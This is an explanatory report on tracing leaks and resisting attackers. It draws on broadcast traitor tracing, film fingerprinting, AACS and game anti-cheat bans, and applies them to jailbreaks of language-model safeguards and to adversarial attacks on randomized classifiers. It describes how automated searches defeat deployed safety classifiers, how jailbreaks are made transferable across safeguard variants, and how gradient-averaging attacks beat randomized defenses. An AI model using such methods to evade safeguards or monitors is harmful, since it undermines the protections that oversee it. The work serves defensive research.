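Chor and colleagues used larger sets of keys to prevent this. To catch up to k traitors, the broadcaster makes many sets of 4k keys and secretly gives each subscriber one random key from each set. In this example there are six sets of eight keys, enough to illustrate the method for two traitors. Subscribers A and B have built a pirate decoder together:

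| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Set 6 | Matches with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate decoder | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | |
| Subscriber A | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Subscriber B | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Subscriber C | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Subscriber D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Subscriber E | 8 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

The broadcaster accuses B, who has the most matches. Two traitors supplied the six keys, so at least one of them must match three or more. An innocent subscriber has a 1 in 8 chance of matching each key, and so matches fewer than one on average. Six sets would be too few in practice, because about 3% of innocent subscribers would match three or more keys by luck, but using more sets reduces this risk. The scheme is meant to find only one traitor, since the others may have contributed very few keys.

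Naor and Pinkas explain in *Threshold Traitor Tracing* that the broadcaster can work out which keys are in the decoder without opening it, by sending test signals and watching which ones the decoder can unscramble.

Tracing large groups this way took a lot of bandwidth. For a million subscribers, up to 1,000 traitors and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false identification, Naor and Pinkas calculate that the best earlier scheme had to send about 21 million encrypted keys with each block of a program, 21 times as many as if every subscriber had a unique key. Their own scheme reduced the number to 4,000 by ignoring decoders that work less than three quarters of the time, since few customers would pay for a decoder that fails even one minute in ten. But each subscriber had to store 53,000 keys instead of 496.

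Both schemes trace keys, so they can't identify a subscriber who records the unscrambled program and shares the recording. In the 1990s, Naor and Pinkas could dismiss this danger because running a pirate television station was costly and risky, but file sharing soon made it cheap to distribute recordings.

### Marked copies

A distributor can trace the film itself by making two slightly different versions of many short segments and giving each customer a different combination. Each segment is called a mark. A leaked copy then identifies the customer who received it, unless several customers collude. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, point out that colluders can compare their copies to find the marks that differ, and then change them.

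Colluders can't find a mark where all their copies are the same. Boneh and Shaw therefore assumed that if every colluder has the same version of a segment, the leaked copy will have that version too. Under this marking assumption, the distributor has some evidence about who colluded, however they mix their copies.

But if the distributor picks each version by coin toss, ten colluders will all have the same version of only 1 segment in 512. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) describes a better way to assign the versions. For each segment, the distributor first picks a probability p at random, favoring values close to 0 or 1, then gives each customer version 1 with that probability. For about 40% of segments, fewer than one customer in ten is expected to get the rarer version.

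When a copy leaks, the distributor checks each segment where the leaked copy contains version 1. Customers who also have version 1 gain √((1 − p)/p) points, and the others lose √(p/(1 − p)) points. If only a tenth of customers have version 1 (p = 0.1), those customers gain three points and the others lose a third of a point. Because the colluders don't know an innocent customer's marks, that customer's gains and losses cancel out on average. The distributor accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

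Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, give the number of marks this requires as

m = 100c² ⌈ln(1/ε)⌉,

where c is the largest number of colluders the distributor wants to catch, ε is the chance of accusing any particular innocent customer, and the brackets mean rounding up.

The number of colluders, c, is squared because the colluders' total score is divided among them. An average colluder's score is proportional to m/c, while an innocent customer's score varies randomly by about √m. For the first to stay a fixed multiple of the second, m has to grow in proportion to c².

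Suppose a film distributor has a million customers, wants to catch colluders working in groups of up to ten, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing anyone innocent. The chance of falsely accusing any given customer must then be one in a billion. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, which rounds up to 21, so the film needs 100 × 10² × 21 = 210,000 marks, which is more than the roughly 173,000 frames in a two-hour film.

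Tardos chose cautious constants. In this example his threshold is 4,200 points, at least nine times the typical random variation in an innocent customer's score. Blayer and Tassa proved that about a quarter of the marks are enough. In their simulations, a constant below 8 usually worked in place of Tardos's 100, which would mean fewer than 16,800 marks here. But Tardos also proved that no code can improve on his by more than a constant factor, so the number of marks must grow with the square of the number of colluders.

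Some of the reduction in code length comes from letting more guilty customers escape. Blayer and Tassa consider this much less serious than accusing an innocent customer, because pirates usually leak again. If each leak has a one in four chance of exposing someone, the distributor will catch a pirate after four leaks on average. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues (2008), in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, found that tolerating such misses could shorten the code by more than half.

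### Sequence keys on high-definition discs

AACS, the Blu-ray encryption system, also includes a tracing feature called sequence keys. *AACS*, a January 2007 post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains how it works. The studio picks a few short snippets, puts perhaps eight variants of each on the disc, and encrypts every variant under a different key. Each player can decrypt only one variant of each snippet. A pirated copy shows which variants its player could decrypt, so each snippet reduces the number of suspects by a factor of about eight. Seven snippets could identify one player among a million if nobody colluded.

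The system needs evidence from several films to identify colluders. *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* (Jin and Lotspiech, 2009) describes a sequence of 255 films, each with 256 versions, in which every player has one key per film. The number of pirated films needed to identify the colluders rises roughly in proportion to how many there are.

At first the studios didn't use sequence keys. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (February 2007) reported seeing none on any disc. A processing key that a hobbyist had published that month narrowed the source only to about 0.2% of players, because every disc then on sale accepted the same 512 processing keys. If the studios had used different sets on different discs, the hobbyist would have had to publish many keys, and each one would have revealed more about the player. *AACS* called the decision a mystery. One reader replied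 that tracing was unnecessary when all the hackers were using the same two software players.

Pirates also prepared for being traced. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft, which sold copying software, extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the administrators had blacklisted the leaked keys. The administrators could identify this player too by examining SlySoft's program, but only after SlySoft started using the new key.

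Jin and Lotspiech, two of the system's designers, write in *Hybrid Traitor Tracing* that they were involved in what they believe was the first large-scale deployment of traitor tracing. They estimated that the original tools could take 15 years, at a minute per test, to test a pirate device built from 100 sets of stolen keys. Their replacement cut this to hours, and AACS adopted it. Yet Meerwald-Stadler, reviewing the field in 2017, could not tell whether anyone had ever used AACS to trace a pirated film, although revoking players' keys had worked to some extent.

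### What could a leaked jailbreak reveal?

A company can mark a film or a key before a customer leaks it, but it can't mark a jailbreak because the attacker writes it. A jailbreak prompt developed by trial and error against one variant of a safeguard may still depend on that variant.

There is some evidence from image classifiers that an attack can be traced to the copy it was made against. *Sitatapatra* (2019) built a different polynomial function into each copy of a classifier, then generated adversarial images (images altered to fool a classifier) against the different copies. A simple program trained on 5,000 of these images could often tell which copy each of 10,000 new ones came from. It did best on attacks that made large, coarse changes. The paper notes that training many different copies was hard, which would limit the method's use for large numbers of customers.

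Suppose a language model's safeguard has 20 features, each with two possible settings. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, enough to give each of a million accounts its own variant. When a jailbreak leaks, the company tries it with both settings of each feature. If it works with only one setting, its author's account probably had that setting. Clear results for all 20 features would identify a single account.

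If a prompt works with both settings of a feature, the company can't tell which setting its author had. If only five of the 20 features affect the prompt, 31,250 accounts remain suspects, and if none do, all million remain. Semantic jailbreaks, such as persona attacks, are the most likely to work on every variant, so tracing would be weakest against the jailbreaks that can do the most damage. A company could combine evidence from several leaks if it changed the variants between them, but it would have to know that all the prompts came from the same account.

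Noise makes it harder to identify the leaker. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, but the company can run the prompt hundreds of times with each setting and compare the success rates. Repetition doesn't help when the prompt happens to work better with a setting its author never had. If each comparison identifies the author's setting correctly 90% of the time, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Nearly every combination of settings is assigned to a customer, so a single error would usually implicate an innocent one.

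More features would allow for mistakes. With 60 features set at random, the company could accuse only accounts that match on at least 53. It would catch the author about 75% of the time, with about a 0.04% chance that at least one of a million innocent accounts also met that threshold. But all 60 features would have to affect whether that prompt works, and a real safeguard is unlikely to have so many.

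### Several accounts, or no secret to keep

Someone who opens ten accounts can act as ten colluders. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) studies a similar problem with image classifiers. As in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021), a seller gives each buyer a different copy to keep attacks on one copy from working on others. An attacker with several copies can combine what they learn from each to attack a copy they don't have.

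Against a language model, the attacker could keep revising a prompt until it worked on all ten accounts. Tardos's method wouldn't catch them, even if a safeguard could have thousands of features. Film pirates have to put one version or the other of each segment into their copy, and the scoring depends on that choice. A prompt can work with both settings of a feature, which hides its origin and makes it more useful to other people. The threat of tracing would give attackers a reason to write more transferable jailbreaks.

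Even a correct trace identifies only an account. Naor and Pinkas thought tracing would deter people most when getting keys required registration and physical identification, because pirates would then struggle to collect many sets of keys. An attacker who can open an account with a throwaway email address loses little when the company closes it, and can keep others in reserve, as SlySoft did with its key. Identity checks would make tracing more effective, but ordinary users would have to go through them too.

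Some people who find jailbreaks publish them under their own names, as researchers often do. The company learns nothing new by tracing them, and they don't fear exposure. Identifying who wrote a public prompt also doesn't stop others from using it.

A company that hosts its own model and keeps records of its users' requests can use a simpler method than tracing by variant, which is to search those records for the leaked prompt and earlier drafts of it. A broadcaster can't do the same because it can't see what happens inside a subscriber's decoder. Tracing by variant would be more useful where the company keeps no such records, or where the model runs on a customer's own machines.

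### Canaries and watermarks

Other methods trace text that comes out of the model. A canary is a unique string planted in a document so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. A company could put a different canary in each account's system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. If someone published those instructions, the canary would show which account they came from. An attacker could remove the canary by comparing the instructions from two accounts or by rewording them.

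A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that people find hard to notice but software can detect. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses codes like Tardos's to give each user a different watermark, so that if several users combine their text, the company can identify at least one of them. This might link a published recipe for a poison to the account that obtained it. The codes can survive the loss of some marks, but the formula for their length has very large constants, so a short answer probably couldn't hold enough marks.

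Canaries and watermarks do not identify the person who wrote a jailbreak. If one person invents a prompt and a thousand others use it, these methods can expose only the people whose results become public.

Researchers have also adapted traitor tracing to leaked copies of whole models. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) trains copies to give distinctive answers to secret questions. If each copy had its own questions, people with several copies could compare the answers and refuse to respond wherever they differed, so the method gives each question and answer to about a quarter of the copies at random. With 2,048 copies in circulation and more than 2,048 questions, it identified leaks almost perfectly when three people colluded. *BlackCATT* (2026) traces leaks by participants who train an image classifier together. Its method usually identified a culprit among up to three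 or four colluders, where simpler marking failed, but the paper notes that a participant could steal an earlier version of the model, which works less well but has weaker marks.

None of these methods traces a jailbreak to its author, and there seems to be no published trial of a method that does so for a language model.

### Accusing the wrong person

Even a small error rate can lead to false accusations if a company investigates often. If each investigation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accusing an innocent customer, a company that investigated 1,000 leaked prompts a year would falsely accuse about one customer a year.

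Colluders may also frame someone deliberately. In *Analysis on AACS' Traitor Tracing Against Mix-and-Match Attacks*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues studied a simplified version of AACS in which the attackers know how the keys are assigned. By choosing carefully among their own variants, colluders could make an innocent player match the pirated films better than any of theirs, however many films the investigators examined. Keeping the assignment secret, as Naor and Pinkas recommend, makes this much harder. With Jin and Lotspiech's method, investigators also look for the smallest group of players that could explain all the films, rather than simply accusing the player with the most matches. They then accuse players only if a larger group is very unlikely to have framed them.

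Even when a trace identifies the right account, the account holder may not be the leaker. Someone may have stolen the account, or several people in an office may share it. A company could reduce the risk of blaming the wrong person by investigating the account before closing it.

Tracing also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A watermark that identifies the account in every answer can expose an employee who used the model to draft an anonymous complaint as easily as someone who extracted a dangerous recipe. Tracing by variant is less intrusive in this respect, because the company only needs to record which account had which variant.

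Finally, customers have to trust the company, which knows every account's variant and could fabricate a match. Naor and Pinkas discuss the same problem in pay television, where a dishonest broadcaster could build a decoder from an honest subscriber's keys and claim to have found it. They thought this unlikely, because companies could already misbehave in similar ways and there was little evidence that they did. They also describe a protocol by Birgit Pfitzmann that lets a broadcaster trace real pirate decoders but not build one to frame a subscriber, though it takes a lot of computation. Without a similar protocol for safeguards, an accused customer would struggle to challenge a trace, because checking it requires seeing how the variants differ, and that information would also help attackers.

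## Why do games delay bans and hide what was detected?

Many online game companies wait after detecting a cheat, sometimes for days, then close thousands of accounts at once without explaining what they detected. They do this because cheat makers can learn from every ban.

Cheats are commercial products. Those for shooting games are usually wallhacks, which show opponents through walls, or aimbots, which aim automatically. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 80 websites that sell cheats and estimated that together they have 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and earn $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. Most of the sites have a status page showing whether each cheat works and whether the game's defenses currently detect it. One customer's ban can therefore warn everyone else who uses the same cheat.

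### What a cheat maker learns from a ban

Riot Games, which makes the shooter Valorant, often detects a cheater immediately but delays the ban. Chavez explains in *Vanguard x VALORANT* that instant bans would let cheat makers "A/B test our detections". A maker could change one part of the cheat, open a new account and see whether Riot banned it. By repeating this, the maker would soon find out what Riot was detecting and remove it.

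Suppose Riot has 20 ways to detect a cheat and uses them one after another, and the cheat's maker needs one day and one test to get around each. With instant bans, the maker gets around all 20 in 20 days. If every ban comes a week late, each round takes eight days, and getting around all 20 takes more than five months. The maker can test many changes at once on separate accounts, but still has to wait a week for the results.

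Waiting also makes the cause of a ban harder to identify. By the time the ban arrives, the player may have used several cheats, and a cheat's maker may have released two updates. If the company bans thousands of other accounts on the same day for different reasons, players learn little from comparing their bans. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, describes a delay of a few days between detection and ban in an older guide for game developers, *Goals and methodology*. The guide lists keeping the cheating community uncertain as one of the system's goals. Valve also refuses to tell banned players which program it found because, according to its page *I've been VAC banned*, this information "would only benefit cheat developers".

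A delay also catches more of a cheat's customers. Suppose a cheat gains 100 users a day. If the game company bans the first day's users immediately, the cheat's status page changes and other players stay away. If the company waits three weeks, it can ban 2,100 users.

### The Dota 2 trap

Valve combined delay with a trap in Dota 2. Some players were using software that read data in the game's memory that was not shown on screen. GameSpot's *Valve Bans More Than 40,000 Players In Huge Dota 2 Cheater Purge* reports that once Valve understood how the software worked, it released an update containing a section of data that the cheats would read but the game never would in normal play. Valve then watched for accounts that read it. According to mxdwn Games (2023), Valve announced on 21 February 2023 that it had permanently banned more than 40,000 accounts for cheating over the previous few weeks.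 PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them* describes the bans as falling on a single day.

The trap was hidden data that honest users never read, so anyone who read it was almost certainly cheating. The random tags on database commands also rely on a part of the system that honest users never use.

Riot used similar traps in League of Legends. In */dev*, mirageofpenguins writes that these traps "only work once" because cheaters examine the resulting bans and quickly find the trap. Delaying the bans lets each trap catch as many people as possible before cheaters discover it.

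Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes placing a decoy character near a player suspected of cheating in Call of Duty. Honest players can't see the decoy, but wallhacks display it and aimbots aim at it, so a player who reacts to it reveals that they are cheating.

### Do delayed bans reduce cheating?

The companies' figures don't isolate the effect of delaying bans. When Riot introduced its Vanguard anti-cheat software to League of Legends, the share of ranked games with a cheater fell below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. The number of games a cheater played before being banned fell from more than 45 to fewer than ten, and the remaining delay was "mostly deliberate", according to a later post by mirageofpenguins, also in */dev*. But Vanguard also stopped many cheats from running at all, and cheating fell as bans became faster. The post describes a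 tradeoff, since quicker bans make cheat makers update sooner, which makes their next version harder to detect.

Detections seem to go out of date quickly. Riot can't release updates during its holiday break, and Koskinas reports in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* that cheating in Valorant rose over one such period and then fell again. This suggests that slowing cheat makers down has some value, though more people may also cheat when they have time off.

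Announcing a detection can also work. After Activision announced that it could detect devices that give players an unfair advantage, use of the devices fell by 59% within two weeks. However, Activision reports that 43% of the users concerned tried again.

Professional cheaters are harder to discourage. According to Wowhead, Blizzard, which makes World of Warcraft, closed or suspended more than 74,000 accounts in one month of 2020, partly in a single wave. Most belonged to players using bots, which automate play, often to collect resources in the game. A Blizzard employee quoted by Blizzard Watch (2020) called bans "a cost of doing business" for organizations that run bots for profit. Blizzard's developers have since said that bot activity may rise after a wave as these organizations start again with new accounts, according to Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season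 of Discovery Phase 2*. New accounts can be cheap. Before Vanguard, a League of Legends account ready for ranked play cost about $1.99.

The best direct comparison of fast and slow punishment found that fast punishment reduced later misconduct more. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) compared Call of Duty players whom moderators punished within three days of a report with those punished after at least a week. But only about 6% of the punished players had cheated. Most had been offensive in voice or text chat, where there is no cheat maker to learn from the ban. Moderators might also have dealt with the worst offenders first, and the study could adjust only for differences it had data on, such as players' scores and accuracy.

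Li and colleagues found that punished cheaters reduced their play more than other offenders did. This may reflect bans rather than deterrence, because the only punishment recorded for the cheaters was removal from the public leaderboard, which usually accompanies a ban.

Some companies now delay bans only very briefly. Blizzard often bans up to 5,000 Overwatch 2 accounts a week, according to its *Defense Matrix*. The developers of Escape from Tarkov say their ban waves happen daily, Insider Gaming reports.

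### What honest players lose

While a company delays a ban, other people have to play against someone it knows is cheating. Chavez admits that these players lose ranking points they worked for, and says Riot plans to refund the points once it bans the cheater. A refund can't undo the experience of losing to a cheater, which may lead more players to cheat (*Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, 2020).

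Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Valve reverses wrongful bans if it finds them, but it does not accept appeals, and a player who doesn't know what Valve detected can't easily show that it was harmless. Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat* records that Valve once banned more than 12,000 Call of Duty players because Steam had updated a game file while the game was running. Valve later reversed the bans and gave each player a free game. In 2023 it wrongly banned Counter-Strike 2 players for using a feature of their AMD graphics cards. After another wave of bans in that game in January 2026, many banned players said they were innocent, and Valve had not commented when PCGamesN published *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players*.

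Riot reports that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its League of Legends bans were for something other than cheating in the game, counting only the mistakes it acknowledged. Stolen accounts are a much larger problem. In Valorant, Riot eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans because someone had stolen the account. At that rate, about 144,000 of the 3.6 million accounts it banned in four years would have been banned for something a thief did. Valve doesn't lift bans on stolen accounts.

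### A refusal is also feedback

People who search for jailbreaks also learn by trial and error, but a company that hosts a language model can't delay its response the way game companies do. A game company can let a detected cheat keep working for a week because the cheat only spoils some matches. If a model gives someone instructions for making a poison, nobody can take them back. The company has to block the answer immediately, so the attacker learns that the attempt failed.

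The company can still keep its reasons secret. If a safeguard enforces eight rules, a refusal that names the rule gives an attacker up to three bits more information than an unexplained one. It also gives a pharmacist with a legitimate question a chance to see the misunderstanding and rephrase. Without an explanation, both have to guess which rule applied, and the pharmacist is likely to give up sooner than the attacker.

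This secrecy mainly slows people who work by hand. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, found that automated search could defeat classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI with no feedback except whether each attempt was blocked. The search triggered many flags.

### Closing accounts

The company can act on those flags. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring batches of requests as well as individual ones. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, but the paper notes that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned. Honest users occasionally trigger a block, but hardly any trigger thousands. A long run of blocked requests is therefore evidence of an attack, though it is less conclusive than the evidence of cheating Valve got when a program read its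 hidden data.

A fast ban works better than a slow one against an attacker searching for a jailbreak. Suppose the search needs 100,000 blocked requests. If the company closes each account after ten, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts, which would cost about $20,000 at the League of Legends price. If the company bans accounts in weekly waves and each account can make 1,000 blocked requests a day, the attacker needs only 15 accounts, for about $30. Delay helps a game because the cheat maker learns nothing until the ban. An attacker on a language model learns from each refusal, so delaying the ban only allows more attempts.

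Delay makes more sense when the company detects something without blocking it. A monitor that compares conversations might flag a series of questions that are harmless separately but together suggest a weapons project. If the model answers as usual, the user can't tell that they have been flagged. The company could gather evidence, then close a group of accounts without revealing what it detected. This is acceptable only while the answers are safe to give, both individually and in combination.

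Banning accounts after a fixed number of blocked requests would also ban innocent users. If a safeguard blocks one harmless request in a thousand, a hospital that sends 10,000 requests a month will average ten blocks a month. The company would have to consider how many requests an account makes and whether the blocked ones resemble one another. An explanation and a real chance to appeal matter more here than in a game, because someone may need the account for work.

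Attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, including stolen ones. Game companies have stronger ways to link a cheater's accounts than model providers do. Valve extends a ban to every account that shares the cheater's phone number, and Riot's anti-cheat software, Vanguard, can recognize a security chip in the player's computer. A model's website can require a phone number, but it can't inspect a visitor's hardware the way Vanguard does.

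### Deliberately useless answers

Some games hide a detection by letting the cheater keep playing at a disadvantage. An earlier *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* from Activision describes making honest players invisible to a detected cheater, reducing the damage the cheater does, or taking away the cheater's weapons. Activision says this protects other players while it studies the cheat, and keeps cheaters "occupied, in the dark".

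Cheaters sometimes find out quickly that they have been detected. PC Gamer's *Activision says CoD's anti-cheat system is catching more miscreants than ever* reports that Activision disrupted more than 55,000 cheaters in one month, and that some complained on social media about their disappearing weapons. A player whose weapons vanish learns about as much as one who gets banned. Activision also dropped a measure that slowed cheaters down and scrambled their controls, because the strange movement distracted other players. Riot chose to spend its time on prevention rather than build features to torment cheaters it had already caught.

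A language model could similarly answer a suspicious request with false instructions, so that the attacker would not know whether the jailbreak had worked. But the attacker will treat an obviously useless answer as a refusal. The false instructions hide the detection only if they are convincing, which means the model has to deceive the person who asked.

That person will often be innocent. Suppose a model receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its safeguard catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the false answers would go to honest users. A refusal would inconvenience them, but a false answer about a drug dose or a chemical reaction could injure them.

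Activision's decoys don't mislead honest players who come under suspicion, because those players never see them. But an honest user under suspicion would read a language model's false answer. Experts are the most likely to notice that an answer is wrong, and an attacker can test the model with questions whose answers they already know. The deception would therefore work best on novices, including honest ones who trust what they read.

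A model can instead give general information and say that it is leaving out the dangerous details. The attacker learns that the safeguard is active, as with any refusal, but nobody receives false instructions. Open refusal seems the better choice, since a false answer is likely to preserve little secrecy.

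## Do randomized classifiers hold against attackers who know about them?

Researchers have tested randomized defenses longest on image classifiers, programs that decide what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but the classifier gets it wrong. In a common test, the attacker may change each color value of each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary classifier correctly identified 88% of unaltered photographs and none of the altered ones from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

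Attackers usually find the alteration by computing a gradient from a copy of the classifier. The gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attackers nudge every pixel in the direction that increases the error, compute the gradient again, and repeat the process hundreds of times if necessary.

### Why randomness seemed to help

An attack like this is tuned to one fixed classifier, so an obvious defense is to vary the classifier. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to at least 2006, when researchers suggested randomizing the boundary between a classifier's categories. Colbaugh and Glass built a moving-target design in 2012 that trained several classifiers on different features of the data and used one of them for each input. Choosing uniformly at random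 gave the best protection. Sethi and colleagues thought such designs revealed so much to an attacker that later attacks would look just like legitimate inputs.

Xie and colleagues built a typical defense for images, which enlarged each picture by a random amount, up to about 10%, and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger blank background. Their dimensions allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position, or about 13.6 bits of entropy. An alteration tuned to one combination often failed on another. The strongest attack they tested used a small set of fixed combinations, and the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8% of the pictures it had originally recognized. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible.

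### Averaging over the defender's choices

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out that attack. Let x be the picture, y its correct category, δ the alteration and ε the largest alteration allowed. The defender applies a random transformation t, drawn from a known set T, before the classifier f sees the picture. If L measures how wrong the classifier is, the attacker looks for the δ that maximizes

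E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)], with t drawn from T and |δ| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the defender's random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore draw a few transformations, average their gradients, take a step, and draw again.

This works because the attacker doesn't have to guess which transformation the defender will use. A photograph of a cat has to remain recognizable after every transformation, so the classifier can't behave very differently from one to the next. Its gradients under different transformations therefore share a large common part and differ by a random part. Averaging ten of them preserves the common part and shrinks the random part by a factor of about three. By following the common part, the attacker finds an alteration that fools the classifier under nearly every transformation.

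Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by random resizing from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. They also attacked a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. They averaged ten gradients at each step of the attack and again reduced accuracy to zero. They examined nine recent defenses in all, not all of them random. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

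Thirteen bits of entropy gave almost no protection here, although the same amount would stop most single guesses at a memory address. An address that is right for one memory layout is usually useless for another, and no address in between works for both. Pixels can change gradually, so the attacker can search for one image that works under every random choice. Such an image also works on the next user's request, whatever random choice that request gets, so the exploit is transferable.

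In these tests, the attacker had a full copy of the classifier and knew the rules for making the random choices. Only the choices were secret. A company that hosts its own model can hide more. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that one defense they broke, which rebuilds each picture from patches of other pictures, might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it does this.

### Several weak defenses together

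A defender could also run several defenses at once, so that an attacker has to beat them all. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three such combinations. One compared the classifier's answers on the original picture, a version with fewer colors and a smoothed version, and rejected the picture if the answers differed too much. Its designers had reported that a simplified version was 98.8% accurate at telling altered pictures of handwritten digits from normal ones when the attacker ignored the defense. He and colleagues designed their attack around the defense and succeeded on every picture they tried. For the digits, the alterations had to be 23% larger than those needed to beat the color reduction alone, while for the CIFAR-10 pictures they didn't have to be larger.

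He et al. also combined three detectors, developed independently by different teams, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The average alteration needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The larger alteration was still invisible.

One reason was that the detectors had overlapping weaknesses. Pictures made to fool one detector also fooled a second 96% of the time. The overlap was only partial, since pictures made for the second detector fooled the first only 21% of the time, but the attacker overcame this by optimizing against all three detectors together.

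*ATHENA* (2020) proposed combining many more defenses, because no set of two or three image transformations worked against every kind of attack. More defenses help only if their weaknesses differ, and text classifiers often share weaknesses. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites a test in which altered texts always fooled the network they were made for, and fooled two other types of network 85% and 90% of the time.

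### The case for choosing a classifier at random

Instead of running every classifier on each picture, the defender can pick one at random. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a small example of how this can help. Half of all items belong to category A and lie at 0 on a line. The rest belong to category B, half of them at −1 and half at +1. The attacker can move any item by up to 1. There are two classifiers:

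- The left classifier answers B for anything below −½ and A for everything else.
- The right classifier answers B for anything above +½ and A for everything else.

Without an attacker, each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the items, namely the B items on the side it ignores. An attacker who knows which classifier is running can make it misclassify every item. Moving the B items to 0 makes either classifier label them A. Moving the A items to −1 makes the left classifier label them B, and moving them to +1 has the same effect on the right one.

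Now suppose the defender flips a coin to choose a classifier for each item. The attacker has to move each A item one way or the other, and fools the chosen classifier only half the time. Randomizing doesn't help with the B items, because the same move fools both classifiers. The overall error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

The coin flip beats these two classifiers but not every fixed classifier. A classifier that always answered A would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did.

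Pinot and colleagues had already proved a more general result, that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower error rate under the worst attack. The defender works out the best attack on the original classifier, builds a second classifier that does best against that attack, and occasionally uses it instead of the original. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't randomize and faces a small penalty for altering pictures, such as a higher risk of detection.

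Pinot and colleagues also concluded that an attack designed to work on every classifier is never the best attack on any particular one. The attacker therefore gives up some effectiveness for transferability. The theorem doesn't quantify this loss, but it was evidently very small against random resizing.

Meunier and colleagues dropped both assumptions about the attacker. They proved that the lowest error rate a defender can guarantee by randomizing equals the highest an attacker can guarantee without seeing the classifier. A defender with the best possible mixture can therefore publish it without losing anything, as in the game with two filters. The best mixture can't be worse than the best fixed classifier, since a fixed classifier is a mixture of one, but Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when it is better. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) gives conditions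 under which randomizing is strictly better in the worst case, provided that the attacker can't predict the random draw.

Both teams used CIFAR-10 to compare their mixtures with adversarial training, in which a developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Pinot and colleagues trained one classifier this way and a second on altered pictures that fooled the first, then used the second for 20% of pictures. Under attack, the mixture was right 55% of the time, compared with 42% for the first classifier alone. Meunier and colleagues gained just over one percentage point, and training took four times as long with two classifiers and twelve times as long with four.

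### The attack that averaged too much

Pinot and colleagues had used an adaptive attack that averaged exactly over the two classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this was the wrong adaptive attack to use.

Suppose moving a picture one unit east fools the first classifier, moving it one unit north fools the second, and the attacker may move it 1.1 units in total. If the defender uses each classifier half the time, an attacker who follows the average gradient moves the picture northeast. Moving it 1.1 units that way takes it only 0.78 units east and 0.78 north, so it fools neither classifier. An attacker who moved it 1.1 units east would fool the first classifier and succeed half the time.

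Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, called ARC, considers the classifiers one at a time. It looks for a small change that would fool the current one, adds this to the alteration found so far, and scales the result back to the permitted size. It keeps the change only if the mixture doesn't become more accurate. They used it on mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method:

| Accuracy under attack | One adversarially trained classifier | Mixture of two, averaging attack | Mixture of two, ARC |
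|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture did worse than the single classifier on all four image datasets. Giving the averaging attack ten random restarts made the mixture look slightly safer, because the extra computation went toward the wrong objective. When robustness was measured with ARC, the best policy was to use the first classifier every time.

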